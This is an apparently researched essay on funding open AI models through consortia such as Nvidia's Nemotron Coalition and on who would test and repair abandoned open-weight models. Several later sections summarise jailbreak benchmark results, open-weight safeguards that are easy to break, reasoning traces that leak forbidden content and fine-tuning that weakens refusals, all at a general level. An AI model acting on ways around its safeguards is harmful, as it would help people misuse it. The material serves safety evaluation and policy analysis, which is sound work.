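It is unclear how firm these commitments are. Nvidia wrote in one place that members "will contribute" data, evaluations and expertise, and in another that they "may contribute" them. Nvidia announced no membership fee. A later, undated list from Nvidia has twelve members, including the newcomers H Company, Nous Research, Prime Intellect and NAVER Cloud. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), also names Databricks and CrowdStrike as partners, along with two newcomers, the cybersecurity firms ReversingLabs and Veracode.

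The Coalition has not yet released a model. On 1 December Nvidia announced that the first, Nemotron 4 Super, would come out in early 2027. A larger version, Ultra, and a cheaper one, Lightning, will follow. In a podcast available on radio.dk, Lambert said he felt sorry for the researchers because "the pressure is really on" after such an announcement.

Until then, the Nemotron models that people can download are Nvidia's own. Nvidia released the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super five days before it launched the Coalition. In October it added Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, which *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) presents as models that companies can adapt with their own data.

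Nvidia publishes much more than Meta or Alibaba does. For Nemotron 3 it released the weights, training data, recipe and evaluation tools, all under the OpenMDW licence. The data includes 25 trillion tokens for pre-training and 40 million examples for post-training, according to the newsletter Turing Post.

### Who decides

Bryan Catanzaro, who leads Nvidia's applied deep learning research, described the Coalition as a series of projects. Each has its own partners, goals and licence. The first project is the base model, and more members will join later projects on post-training. Nvidia has announced no board, voting rules or separate legal body.

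Turing Post found nothing in the launch announcement to suggest democratic governance, and called the arrangement "open in output and centralized in coordination". Nvidia supplies the computing power and owns the Nemotron trademark. In the announcement's legal notes, it also kept "sole discretion" over what it releases and when. That wording is probably standard, but it accurately describes the members' position.

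The Coalition is not neutral, since Nvidia alone can change the models' name or direction. It most resembles PyTorch before 2022, when many companies contributed but Meta owned the project. Its members have less to lose than PyTorch's chip makers did, because each can keep developing its own products and leave if Nvidia makes a choice it dislikes.

### Why a chip seller gives models away

Nvidia trains models partly to learn what its next chips should do. Large customers such as Google and Meta have little reason to share what they know about training, so Nvidia has to find out for itself. For Nemotron 3, it stored most of the numbers used in training in about four bits each, a format that its Blackwell chips process quickly. Catanzaro said that nobody outside Nvidia had pre-trained a model of that size this way. He also said that Nemotron's first purpose was to "make it possible for NVIDIA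 to continue to exist as a company".

Its other purpose is to support developers who might buy Nvidia's chips. Catanzaro estimated that less than a third of the computing used to build an AI system goes to the model itself. Running experiments and generating synthetic training data take most of the rest. Developers who start from Nvidia's published data and recipes can skip some of that work, but will probably do the rest on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has put more than 500 people on Nemotron, according to Interconnects' *Why NVIDIA builds open models*.

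Nvidia also wants many customers. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that if a few AI companies bought most of its chips, they could design their own and cut its profits. Open models help smaller companies stay in business and run AI on their own machines. In *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, Martindale (2026) linked the December releases to falling prices for rented chips in Asia, which give Nvidia another reason to encourage customers to run models locally.

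Nvidia gains from closed models as well as open ones, because developers of both buy its chips. Nvidia's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, summing up the company's position as "It's proprietary and open". Gaining from both makes Nvidia a more dependable sponsor of open models than a company that sells access to models, but its support still depends on whether open models help it sell chips.

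### If Nvidia withdrew

In the April 2026 Interconnects essay *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, Lambert described three ways Nvidia might pull back. Nemotron could become good enough to compete with Nvidia's biggest customers. Those customers could switch to their own chips, leaving Nvidia without spare cash. Or Nvidia could do so well that it kept its best models for itself.

None of these has happened, but Huang, the Coalition's main supporter, briefly left Nvidia in November. Nvidia announced his resignation on the 12th, and two days later Lambert wrote that the money Huang had been putting into open models "will very likely dry up". The board reinstated Huang less than two weeks after the resignation, saying that input from the US government had made it confident he was not a national security risk (Stanciuc (2026), in *'I can't wait to get back to work'*). Nvidia announced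 Nemotron 4 Super the following week.

The episode was too short to show whether the funding would have survived without Huang, because a new chief executive would have needed months to change the budget. But Lambert's reaction shows that one informed observer thought a lot depended on Huang.

If Nvidia withdrew, the Coalition would probably end, because it has no legal body to hold money and no computing power of its own. Mistral might be able to continue with the base model, depending on the terms it agreed with Nvidia. Most of the others are start-ups. Thinking Machines was about to raise money at a valuation of $40 billion, but Lambert thought even that would not let it keep up with the closed companies for long.

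If Nvidia abandoned Nemotron, the public would still have Nemotron 3 and would be better off than users of an abandoned Qwen. Another team could study the data and recipe and train a similar model under the same licence, but it would have to give the model a new name and replace Nvidia's researchers and computers.

### Lambert's case for a consortium

Lambert reached his view after talking with Percy Liang, a Stanford professor who leads Marin, another fully open model project. Lambert sees the Nemotron Coalition as one rich company's attempt to start something that many companies will later have to fund.

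*Training costs are rising from millions of dollars to billions.* Lambert believes this has already pushed non-profits out of building the largest models, which fits the reasons Ai2's chairman gave for the institute's difficulties. But the claim is about models close to the frontier, and a group that accepted a weaker model could spend far less. Olmo 3 probably cost about $15 million, including experiments.

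*A company that openly releases its best model gives up revenue.* As models improve, selling access to them becomes more profitable. Lambert therefore expects more companies to release small open models and fewer to release models near the frontier. He predicted that the Chinese start-ups Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu would face this pressure first.

Meta's behaviour since April fits this prediction, but the Chinese companies have kept publishing. In November Lambert still placed Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro far ahead of Thinking Machines' model, the best Western open model he named. A reader of Interconnects objected that he had treated Chinese developers too much alike. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek have much more money behind them than the start-ups, so they may be able to give models away for years.

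*Companies that depend on open models will want a secure supply.* Demand would grow if the strongest closed models never went on general sale, as seemed possible for Claude Mythos in April. This step is plausible, but a company can also protect itself by being ready to switch models, which costs much less than training one.

*Many companies will therefore share the cost.* Lambert thinks many would pay a tenth of it, or a fiftieth if the group grew large enough. In return, members could influence choices such as the models' sizes, or get early access to prepare their own software.

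Lambert himself doubts the last step, writing that his instinct is to say that "this idea will fail". Training a model requires a team to fit every part of the process together around one clear aim, whereas a committee tries to please all its members. BigScience had the same difficulty with BLOOM.

Money may not be enough either. Lambert quoted a podcast in which Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that the shortage is of talent. Most of the best researchers work at a few large companies, and the others are spread over a hundred start-ups. Patel pointed out that Google DeepMind, Meta and the makers of Grok had all at times fallen behind Chinese developers despite spending more.

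Lambert still concludes that economic pressure will make a consortium inevitable. That pressure would make more companies want an open model, but it would not necessarily lead any of them to pay for it, because a company that stays out can download the same weights.

### When a company would join

A simple calculation shows how serious this problem is. Suppose that a model costs *c* and that *n* members split the cost equally. A company that joins pays *c/n*. It gains in two ways:

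- It raises the chance that the model exists. If the model is worth *v* to the company, and *p* is the chance that its membership decides whether the model gets built, this gain is worth *p·v* on average.
- It gets benefits that the group reserves for members, worth *s*.

A company that cares only about its own return will join if

*s* + *p·v* > *c/n*

The full value *v* does not appear on the left because the company would get most of it anyway. If the others will build the model regardless, *p* is zero and only the reserved benefits can justify the fee.

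Suppose a model costs $1 billion, and 50 members pay $20 million each. The model is worth $100 million to each member, and each has a 5% chance of being the one whose decision determines whether it gets built. Then *p·v* is $5 million, so the reserved benefits must be worth more than $15 million to each member. Without those benefits, every company would rather free-ride than join, even though the model would be worth $5 billion to the 50 companies together, five times its cost.

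The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Hypothetical case | Each member's share | *p·v* | Reserved benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 members, as above | $20 million | $5 million | More than $15 million |
| The same, but the model has only an even chance of being good enough to use | $20 million | $2.5 million | More than $17.5 million |
| 10 members, each with a 25% chance of being decisive | $100 million | $25 million | More than $75 million |
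| 50 members, after other open models disappear and *v* rises to $500 million | $20 million | $25 million | None |
| 50 members and a $15 million model worth $10 million to each | $0.3 million | $0.5 million | None |

The second case puts Patel's worry about talent into numbers. The fourth is close to what Lambert expects. While Alibaba, Moonshot and others keep publishing strong models, a shared model is worth only as much as it improves on theirs, so *v* is low. In an early December podcast that covered Amazon's new model Ergo, Lambert was also more hopeful about American open models (radio.dk). Good news about these models weakens the case for a consortium.

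The organisers could try to raise *p* by collecting pledges and promising to cancel the project unless all 50 companies signed. Each company would then know that its refusal would stop the model, so *p* would be close to 1, and paying $20 million for something worth $100 million would be easy to justify. But if only 49 signed, the organisers could still go ahead at $20.4 million each. Every company would know this, so some would wait for the others to pay.

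By the same calculation, a company that gains more than *c* from a model will build it alone, whoever else benefits, which is why Nvidia can act without a consortium. Nvidia's partners pay no announced fee, so small benefits, such as a model that suits their products or the publicity of working with Nvidia, are enough for them to take part.

The equation leaves out goodwill and politics. Companies funded OpenSSL after Heartbleed even though each one's contribution had little chance of being decisive, because the amounts were small and the bug was very embarrassing. A $20 million share is about 67 times what each company pledged over three years.

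### Benefits for members only

In the example, the group would have to offer its 50 members at least $750 million in private benefits to get a $1 billion model built. Each obvious way of providing these benefits makes the model less open or the group less neutral.

Early access is the simplest option. Members could, for example, use a new model for six months before everyone else. But the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so the public might get a model that others had already overtaken. A short delay would be worth little to members, while a long one would make the group a closed developer that publishes its old models.

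The group could instead let members steer the work. One member may want a small model for phones and another a large one for coding, and a single training budget cannot serve all 50 members equally. Influence is worth $15 million only to those who get the model they want. The group could sell more influence to the members who pay most, but that would come close to the corporate capture that foundations exist to prevent. Software foundations mostly avoid this problem because they sell influence cheaply. A Platinum seat at the PyTorch Foundation costs $350,000 a year, so $20 million would pay for 57 years of membership.

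Some benefits to members do less damage because everyone still gets the weights, data and code on the same day. Members' engineers could work on the training team and bring back skills for adapting the model. The group could also offer members technical support or test the model on their tasks. The Nemotron Coalition partly works like this, since Cursor's own evaluation datasets should make the shared model better at what Cursor needs. It is doubtful that companies would value such help at $15 million, but it could be worth the much smaller shares in a cheaper project.

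### Sharing a kernel and sharing a model

One reader of Interconnects argued that the Linux Foundation works because "vendors fight on their distros, not the kernel". Distros, or distributions, are the complete systems that the companies paying for Linux build around the kernel. With AI, the reader argued, companies compete on the model. Each developer in the group would therefore keep its best work to itself and want the shared model to stay a little worse than its own.

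This objection is strong against a consortium of Google, Meta and OpenAI, but much weaker against one made up of companies that use models or sell related products such as chips, hosting or security software. PyTorch fits this pattern, since chip makers did more work on it after Meta gave up control, while other companies did not. Most of the Nemotron Coalition's partners also sell products built on models. Mistral sells its own models and is still helping to build the base model, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is contributing its best methods.

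Another reader predicted that members would compete by adding private improvements, leaving the shared model as "a minimum viable starting point". The Linux kernel also fits that description, and companies still pay for it. A group could share the expensive base model and let each member do its own post-training, which is roughly how Nvidia has divided the work.

This division has a drawback. In an October essay, Lambert attributed much of the recent progress in AI to reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The practice tasks that work best resemble the tests or jobs the model will face. If members kept those tasks to themselves, they would find it easier to agree on a shared base model, but that model would be further behind the finished products. A member with a good post-training team could still use it, while a small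 company or a public body would get a much less capable assistant.

### The size of the bill

A $1 billion model would cost more than three times the Linux Foundation's forecast 2025 revenue of about $311 million. One member's $20 million share would be more than double the foundation's annual budget for the Linux kernel. The group would have to raise a similar sum for each new generation of the model.

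Companies do donate large amounts when they can give in kind, as Anthropic did with its usage credits for Project Glasswing. Cloud companies could give a consortium computing time, which costs them less than its list price when they have spare machines. Lambert reports that chips are in very short supply, so this may not be a good time to ask. A company that supplied most of the computing power could also end the project by withdrawing that support, regardless of the bylaws.

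A model like Olmo 3 would be far easier to pay for. Fifty members could cover its estimated $15 million for $300,000 each, the same amount the Core Infrastructure Initiative asked of each company over three years. Valkey's backers had an even easier decision because they already sold or relied on the software and employed people who knew the code. But a company that wants to replace Qwen or Kimi would get little from a cheap model that is much less capable.

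### Public money

A government can avoid the joining problem by funding the whole model from taxes, since taxpayers cannot opt out and wait for others to pay. Switzerland did this with Apertus. In September 2026 the Open Source Initiative and the Open Forum for AI, a group of universities and non-profits led by Carnegie Mellon University, supported calls for the United States to develop more open models. They asked industry, universities and government to invest, but the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) does not specify an amount.

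Public grants have so far been much too small to fund frontier models. The US National Science Foundation contributes about $15 million a year to Ai2, and at that rate a $1 billion model would take about 67 years to fund. Governments can also free-ride on one another. Singapore's national AI programme built on Switzerland's Apertus model without having to train it, and another country might reasonably wait for the next Swiss model.

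National aims can help fund a shared model, because a government may pay for one that serves its own languages or reduces its dependence on foreign companies. Those aims can also make the model less useful to others. Nvidia presented its December releases as a way to advance American technology leadership, although the Coalition's members include French, Indian and South Korean companies. This tension would be sharper if the US government paid for the model, and Washington discussed whether to restrict open models in the summer of 2026.

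Researchers could also start with a smaller model for one field. The SAIR Foundation's *Building Open Models for the Mathematical Community* invites mathematicians to build open models for tasks such as checking references and formalising proofs. Mathematicians would set the priorities and decide how the project uses their data, and industry partners would supply computing power. A specialised model should cost less than a general one, and the people who want it can contribute problems and proofs instead of money. The foundation has not yet announced a budget or named the industry partners.

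## Who would run the safety evaluations

A consortium that trained a shared model would also have to test it before release and deal with any flaws afterwards. Today the company that trains a model usually does this work, so the work is likely to stop when the company loses interest.

### What a company does when it releases a model

Before publishing a model, a careful developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The developer also trains the model to refuse harmful requests, checks how well the refusals hold up, and publishes some of the results. If the tests go badly, it may keep the model private. After a release, it receives reports of flaws and decides how to respond.

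OpenAI did much of the safety evaluation for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that platforms can use to moderate what people post. It worked for months with ROOST, a charity that makes online safety tools, to test the model and write its documentation. OpenAI published a report on the model's safety performance along with the weights.

Other developers have done less. By July 2025, when *Beyond the Binary* came out, Meta had released Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs. One company could judge a model too dangerous to publish while another released a similar one after minimal testing. A year later the cloud company Ubicloud wrote that independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist".

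If a developer stops work on a model, some of its safety work survives:

| Task | What remains | What ends |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Results the company has published | Tests against new methods of attack |
| Training the model to refuse | Refusals already built into the weights | Retraining when someone finds a way around them |
| Publishing results | Old reports, if someone keeps them online | Corrections and updates |
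| Handling reports of flaws | Nothing, unless someone takes over the job | Replies, investigations and warnings |
| Deciding whether to withhold a model | Nothing for published weights, which are already out | The company's control over successors, which passes to whoever trains them |

The old test results also become less reliable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) warned that the findings of a safety audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommended that they expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The paper concerns commercial systems that change constantly. Abandoned weights stay the same, but attackers keep finding new methods and users connect old models to new tools.

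### MLCommons and its AILuminate benchmark

The non-profit MLCommons runs the closest thing to a shared safety test. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation like the Linux Foundation, and sponsors help to pay for its safety benchmarks. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists more than 80 organisations that have taken part in the working group behind the benchmarks, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, universities and US national laboratories. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, although they publish some of the most widely used open models.

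The main benchmark, AILuminate, covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime and weapons of mass harm to defamation and careless medical advice. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, testers send a model 12,000 secret prompts per language, 1,000 for each hazard. Several AI models assess whether each answer breaks a written standard. The grade depends on how the model compares with a reference system that combines the results of the two safest small open-weight models.

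MLCommons has also drafted a version that tests resistance to jailbreaks. These are the grades, with the percentages that separate them in the draft:

| Grade | Harmful answers compared with the reference | Share of harmful answers in the jailbreak draft |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of answers, whatever the reference does | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | 0.1–7.7% |
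| Good | Half to one and a half times as many | 7.7–23.1% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times as many | 23.1–46.3% |
| Poor | More than three times as many | Over 46.3% |

These boundaries imply that the reference system gave harmful answers to about 15.4% of the prompts. A model could give harmful answers to more than a fifth of the prompts and still be rated "Good". The reference can also change between versions of the benchmark, so a "Good" rating may mean different things in different years.

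MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives the first grades, for 15 systems from 2024. Among the open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters received Very Good and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 received Good. Ai2's 7-billion-parameter Olmo, the only fully open model on the list, got the only Poor. Mistral Large rose from Fair to Good when Mistral added an output filter, so whoever runs a model can make up for some of its weaknesses.

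In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of the 39 systems got a lower grade under jailbreak attack than on ordinary harmful prompts, and six of them fell by two grades. None did better than Good under attack. The results show a widespread weakness, but a company can't use them to choose a more resistant model, because MLCommons concentrates on open-weight models and hides their names while a benchmark is in development.

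AILuminate could replace only part of a developer's own testing. It uses single prompts that imitate people with little or moderate knowledge, so it does not measure whether a model could carry out a long hacking operation or help an expert build a weapon. It also does not test usefulness, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

A safety test that grades only a model's final answer might miss some leaks. Ubicloud compared Claude Opus 4.8 with three open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the open models did worse. Sometimes their final answers were harmless but their visible reasoning contained the forbidden content. The study comes from one cloud company, but other testers could easily check this finding.

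### Can MLCommons judge its own participants?

Several companies in MLCommons's working group make models that MLCommons grades. MLCommons replies that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation's mission, that several outside suppliers write the prompts, and that companies have little long-term reason to cheat. Keeping the prompts secret is probably the best safeguard, because a company can't easily train its model on questions it has never seen.

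Companies have more influence over which results appear. MLCommons offered to include sponsors' models in the first public results. The French edition of its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* leaves out three eligible models, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, because their makers had banned benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. Nvidia's was a version of Llama 3.3 that anyone could download and test, so MLCommons presumably left it out as a courtesy.

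In February 2026, MLCommons announced an assurance programme backed by Google, KPMG, Microsoft and Qualcomm (MLCommons, 2026). Developers will be able to test their models privately before release, then take an official test that produces a simple risk label. Two of the backers make AI models that could carry the label. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, use standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and require a waiting period before anyone moves between the auditor and a company it audits. A label for buyers who can't judge the tests themselves would need rules like these.

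The free version of AILuminate may be more useful than the label to a foundation looking after an abandoned model. Anyone can run its 12,000 public practice prompts with an open model as the judge, and MLCommons expects the results to be roughly the same as in the official test. The foundation could also see which prompts the model failed, whereas the official test returns only grades.

### The Appia Foundation and the Open Secure AI Alliance

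The Linux Foundation opened two bodies for AI safety and security in 2026, and neither regularly tests models. The Appia Foundation, announced on 17 June (Linux Foundation, 2026), writes criteria that other organisations can use to assess AI systems. Its 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the industrial companies Ericsson and Siemens, and the insurance firm Armilla AI. The announcement includes no budget and no results for any model, open or closed.

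Appia wants companies to reuse evidence. If a developer shows that its model meets one of Appia's criteria, a company building on the model can rely on that result instead of repeating the assessment. This would save money while the developer is active. If the developer left, companies could keep using evidence that nobody was updating, unless the criteria gave it an expiry date.

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July with 36 partners. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists them, including Cisco, Hugging Face, IBM, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation itself. Five weeks later the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation. Techzine reported that Nvidia was stepping back so that no single vendor would steer the Alliance. Members mostly contribute software, and Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*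 lists Microsoft's bug-finding agents and a system from IBM and Red Hat for signing patches.

The Open Secure AI Alliance argues in *AI security has to be built in the open* that security depends on the whole system around an agent, including its tools and permissions. This is sensible, because a company running an open model can restrict what the model may do even if the company can't retrain it. But the Alliance has not published safety grades for models.

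The Linux Foundation's draft plan for sharing reports of AI incidents is closer to what an abandoned model would need. *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential exchange modelled on NASA's system for reporting aviation problems. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect reports of incidents and near misses involving open and proprietary systems, warn affected organisations, and publish lessons and tests. No single company or industry would control its findings. In August it was only a proposal open for comment.

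### ROOST and safety tools

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a 501(c)(3) charity that gives online platforms free software for finding and removing harmful content. Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) reported that ROOST had raised more than $27 million by its launch. ROOST's *Partnerships* lists Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox among its founding partners, along with several philanthropic groups.

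ROOST's tools are useful when the model itself can't be trusted. Its *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* explains that gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever written policy an organisation gives it. A company hosting an old model could therefore use it to check the model's answers, and rewrite the policy when a new danger appears. Smaller filters are becoming available too. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, October 2026) introduced one with 1.7 billion parameters that is fast enough for live chat.

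ROOST has also shown how a charity can take over technology from a company. According to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026), it used philanthropic donations to buy the technology of Cove, a moderation start-up, in July 2025. Cove had run its product as an online service, so ROOST spent several months turning it into software that other organisations could run themselves. The first version came out in February 2026, and more than 50 people have since contributed code, documentation, bug reports or reviews.

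A foundation could try the same with an AI start-up about to close, buying its training data and code as well as its name. This would work only if the start-up was willing to sell and had the right to pass on the data. Alibaba or Meta would have much less reason to agree, because either could end a model line and keep using its data for closed models.

ROOST doesn't grade models, and OpenAI is both a partner and the maker of one of its main tools. ROOST can still help people judge a model independently, because anyone can download the weights of that safety tool and check how it behaves.

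### Government institutes

Governments can test abilities that a trade association would find difficult or dangerous to test, such as helping with weapons. Britain set up its AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, to evaluate advanced models. Davies (2025) reported in a December talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the institute had found the safeguards of open-weight models much easier to break than those of closed ones.

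A publicly funded institute doesn't rely on the companies it tests to pay its staff. Its independence from politicians is less certain, especially in a country whose government has considered restricting open models. Singapore has a different arrangement, in which the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of a government agency, develops testing frameworks with a wider community and works with MLCommons.

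Open weights make some kinds of independent testing easier. An institute needs a company's cooperation to look inside a closed model, but it can download open weights and study them on its own machines. It can also retest them years later, whereas a company might have retired a closed model by then. But nothing obliges an institute to test open models, and one with limited staff will probably put the newest and most capable models first.

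The training records are harder to get. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, with auditors getting more access to private information at the higher levels. Current practice reaches the lowest level at most, and the top two are not yet feasible. If a developer left without handing over its records, even a good auditor could study only the weights and whatever the company had published.

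### Why a repaired model may not reach its users

Software updates also spread slowly, but the users who install them are usually no worse off. A repaired model is harder to distribute.

Because nobody can recall the old weights, a steward can only publish a new version and ask people to switch.

Users may not want to switch to a repaired model because they would have to repeat any fine-tuning, and the new version might refuse some harmless requests or do worse at a task they care about. Someone who wants to misuse the model has the strongest reason to keep the faulty version.

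Anyone with the weights can also undo the repair by further training, sometimes without meaning to. *Beyond the Binary* cites research showing that fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose can weaken its safeguards, and that standard tests often miss the change. A foundation could publish a safe model that passes every test and still find unsafe versions of it in use a week later.

These limits apply equally to a company, so they don't count against foundations in particular. They make testing before release more important for models than for software. A steward would also achieve more by working with the companies that host a model than by appealing to individual users, because one host can replace the weights or add a filter for all its customers.

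### What model cards leave out

A model card is a page that describes a model, usually on the site where people download it. It is often the only safety information that a company adapting an open model will see. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026:

| Information | Models | Share |
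|---|---|---|
| Any model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety information | 376 | 75.2% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Policy on acceptable use | 106 | 21.2% |

The safety figure is less reassuring than it looks because a model card could count if it only warned that the model "may generate harmful content". Such warnings often don't say which tests the developer ran, how the model failed, or which attacks weaken it. The researchers also searched for words connected with particular risks, and the cards for 256 models mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards.

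The figure for use policies depends on whether one counts Alibaba's policy for Qwen. The researchers left it out because neither the cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen accounts for 19.2% of the sample, so counting its policy would raise the figure to about 40%. But a user who never sees the policy is unlikely to follow it, and Qwen's permissive licences don't require anyone to.

Popular models did not have better documentation, and downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much governance text their model cards contained. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google mentioning safety more often than Qwen. User demand therefore doesn't seem to make developers write better cards, although word count is only a rough measure of quality.

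The study's most important finding for a steward is that cards often don't say which other models were used to train a model. A developer may train its model on text that another model wrote, or use another model's judgements to teach it what to refuse. If the card omits this, nobody can tell whether a fault in the older model has passed to the newer one. The researchers propose a standard safety card that lists these influences and explains how the developer tested the model. A foundation could require one for every model it hosts.

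### A serious flaw in an abandoned model

Suppose Alibaba ended Qwen, and a year later a researcher found a simple way to make a popular 32-billion-parameter Qwen model give detailed help with a chemical weapon.

The researcher would probably send the report to Alibaba first, but the people who trained the model might no longer work there, and the licence would not oblige anyone to reply. Hugging Face could put a warning on the download page. SAFE might also accept the report if the proposal goes ahead, though it deals mainly with incidents and near misses. A foundation could fill this gap quite cheaply by publishing a contact address and paying someone to reply.

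Whoever received the report would have to be careful about publishing it, even after a fix came out, because the details could help attackers for as long as people kept old copies of the model. It would be better to warn hosting companies privately and give the public only a general description.

Hosts could then block answers about the dangerous subject before anyone retrained the model, by adding the subject to the written policy of a filter such as gpt-oss-safeguard. People running the model on their own machines could run it without the filter.

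*Who can retrain the model?* The Apache licence would let anyone with enough skill and computing power do it. Olmo 3's figures give a rough idea of the cost. All the post-training for its 32-billion-parameter model took nine days on 1,024 GPUs:

9 × 24 × 1,024 × $2 ≈ $440,000

A small repair should cost much less than repeating all of that, although the experiments needed to find a good one would add to the cost. The team would also have to write its own training examples, because Alibaba has not published the ones it used. A foundation with a few rich members could afford this for a model of this size, but repairing a much larger model would cost more.

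The foundation would test the repaired model first, using many variations of the original method and ordinary tasks to check that the model was still useful. The free version of AILuminate could show whether the repair had weakened other refusals. But AILuminate would probably not reproduce a specialised weapons problem, so the foundation would need a government institute or another expert to test that. Otherwise, only the people who made the repair would be judging it.

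If a flaw were found in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, a foundation or Hugging Face could use recorded links between models to warn the developers of its variants. Rai's figure of more than 300,000 variants of Alibaba's models suggests that many have such a link. The warning would not reach developers who had released copies under new names or trained models on Qwen's answers. Developers who got the warning would have to test their own versions, since fine-tuning could have removed the flaw or made it worse. They would then have to choose between repeating their fine-tuning on the repaired weights and adding a filter.

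Different organisations could do each of these jobs today, but none has agreed to do so for an abandoned model. A foundation would be most useful as a coordinator. It wouldn't need to train a new generation of Qwen for this, but it would need a budget before the report arrived.

### When the EU AI Act treats a foundation as a developer

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the Cyber Resilience Act, places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that trained the model and put it on the EU market. A foundation that retrains someone else's model can also become a provider.

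The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 base the decision mainly on how much computation the change takes. A modifier normally becomes a provider if

*M* > *T*/3

where *M* is the computation used for the change and *T* is the computation used to train the original. Repeating all of Olmo 3's post-training would take about a fifth of the time that its pre-training and related stages took. By this rule, a foundation could make a fairly large repair to a similar model without becoming its provider.

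For an abandoned model, the foundation may not know *T* or have a good way to estimate it. The guidelines then replace *T* with 10²⁵ calculations if the original model counts as carrying "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, and with 10²³ otherwise. In the second case, the limit is one third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². If each GPU did 3 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 1,024 of them would pass that limit in about 30 hours. The same repair could therefore make a foundation a provider if the original developer had kept its figures secret, but not if it had published them.

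A foundation that became the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model would have duties only for its own changes. It would need a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of the new training data. The Act also requires technical documentation, except for models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights and architecture. An organisation that already employs lawyers can manage these duties.

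The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. If a foundation modified such a model enough to become its provider, it would have to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and reduce any serious risks. It would also have to report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though the latter duty fits poorly with weights that anyone can download. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

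These rules could discourage foundations from making the largest repairs. A foundation that only hosted the old weights would probably not become their provider, because it would not have changed them. Preserving a flawed model may therefore be legally safer than repairing it, although the public would be better off with the repair. The Commission could fix this by treating safety repairs to abandoned models differently from other changes.

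### Should a foundation refuse to release a model?

Software foundations already reject projects, usually because of their licences or how the projects are run. Refusing a model because it is dangerous would be a new kind of decision for them, and they would find little guidance in the open-source tradition, whose licences don't restrict use.

The main argument for refusing to publish a model is that publication can't be undone. *Beyond the Binary* recommends releasing advanced models in stages, with wider access only after a developer has shown that it can manage the risks. A foundation could give a new model to selected researchers first and publish the weights only if their tests went well. It would have less commercial reason to hurry than a company would. If several foundations used the same thresholds, a developer would find it harder to seek out one with looser standards.

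Opponents reply that refusing to publish a model achieves little if someone else publishes an equally capable one. A foundation's decision would not bind the few companies that make the strongest open models. Defenders would also lose access to a model they could run and adapt themselves. The Linux Foundation points to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, whose staff could not analyse the attack with closed models and used open ones instead. This is a fair argument, though one incident doesn't show that every model is more useful to defenders than to attackers.

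Another objection is that neither the large AI companies nor the Linux Foundation would look neutral if either side set the thresholds alone. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to several of the bodies that might write the thresholds, and all three sell access to closed models, so they could exaggerate the danger of a free competitor. The Linux Foundation has the opposite bias, since it campaigns for open weights and hosts many projects that benefit from them.

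Whether a foundation should refuse to preserve or publish a model's weights probably depends largely on when it gets involved. If it is asked to preserve weights that millions of people already have, refusing would mostly remove a reliable copy and a place to put warnings. If it trains a new model, no one else can publish those weights, so its decision has a real effect. The case for refusal is strongest when the new model would be clearly more dangerous than anything already available.

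Such a foundation could keep the release decision away from its sponsors, much as CNCF keeps its board out of technical decisions. A safety committee could publish its thresholds before training began, commission tests from people the sponsors don't employ, and have the power to stop the release. Sponsors would have to commit the money in advance, so that they couldn't withdraw it to punish the committee for stopping a release. They would also have to accept that they might each pay millions of dollars for a model that was never released, which would make a consortium even harder to organise.
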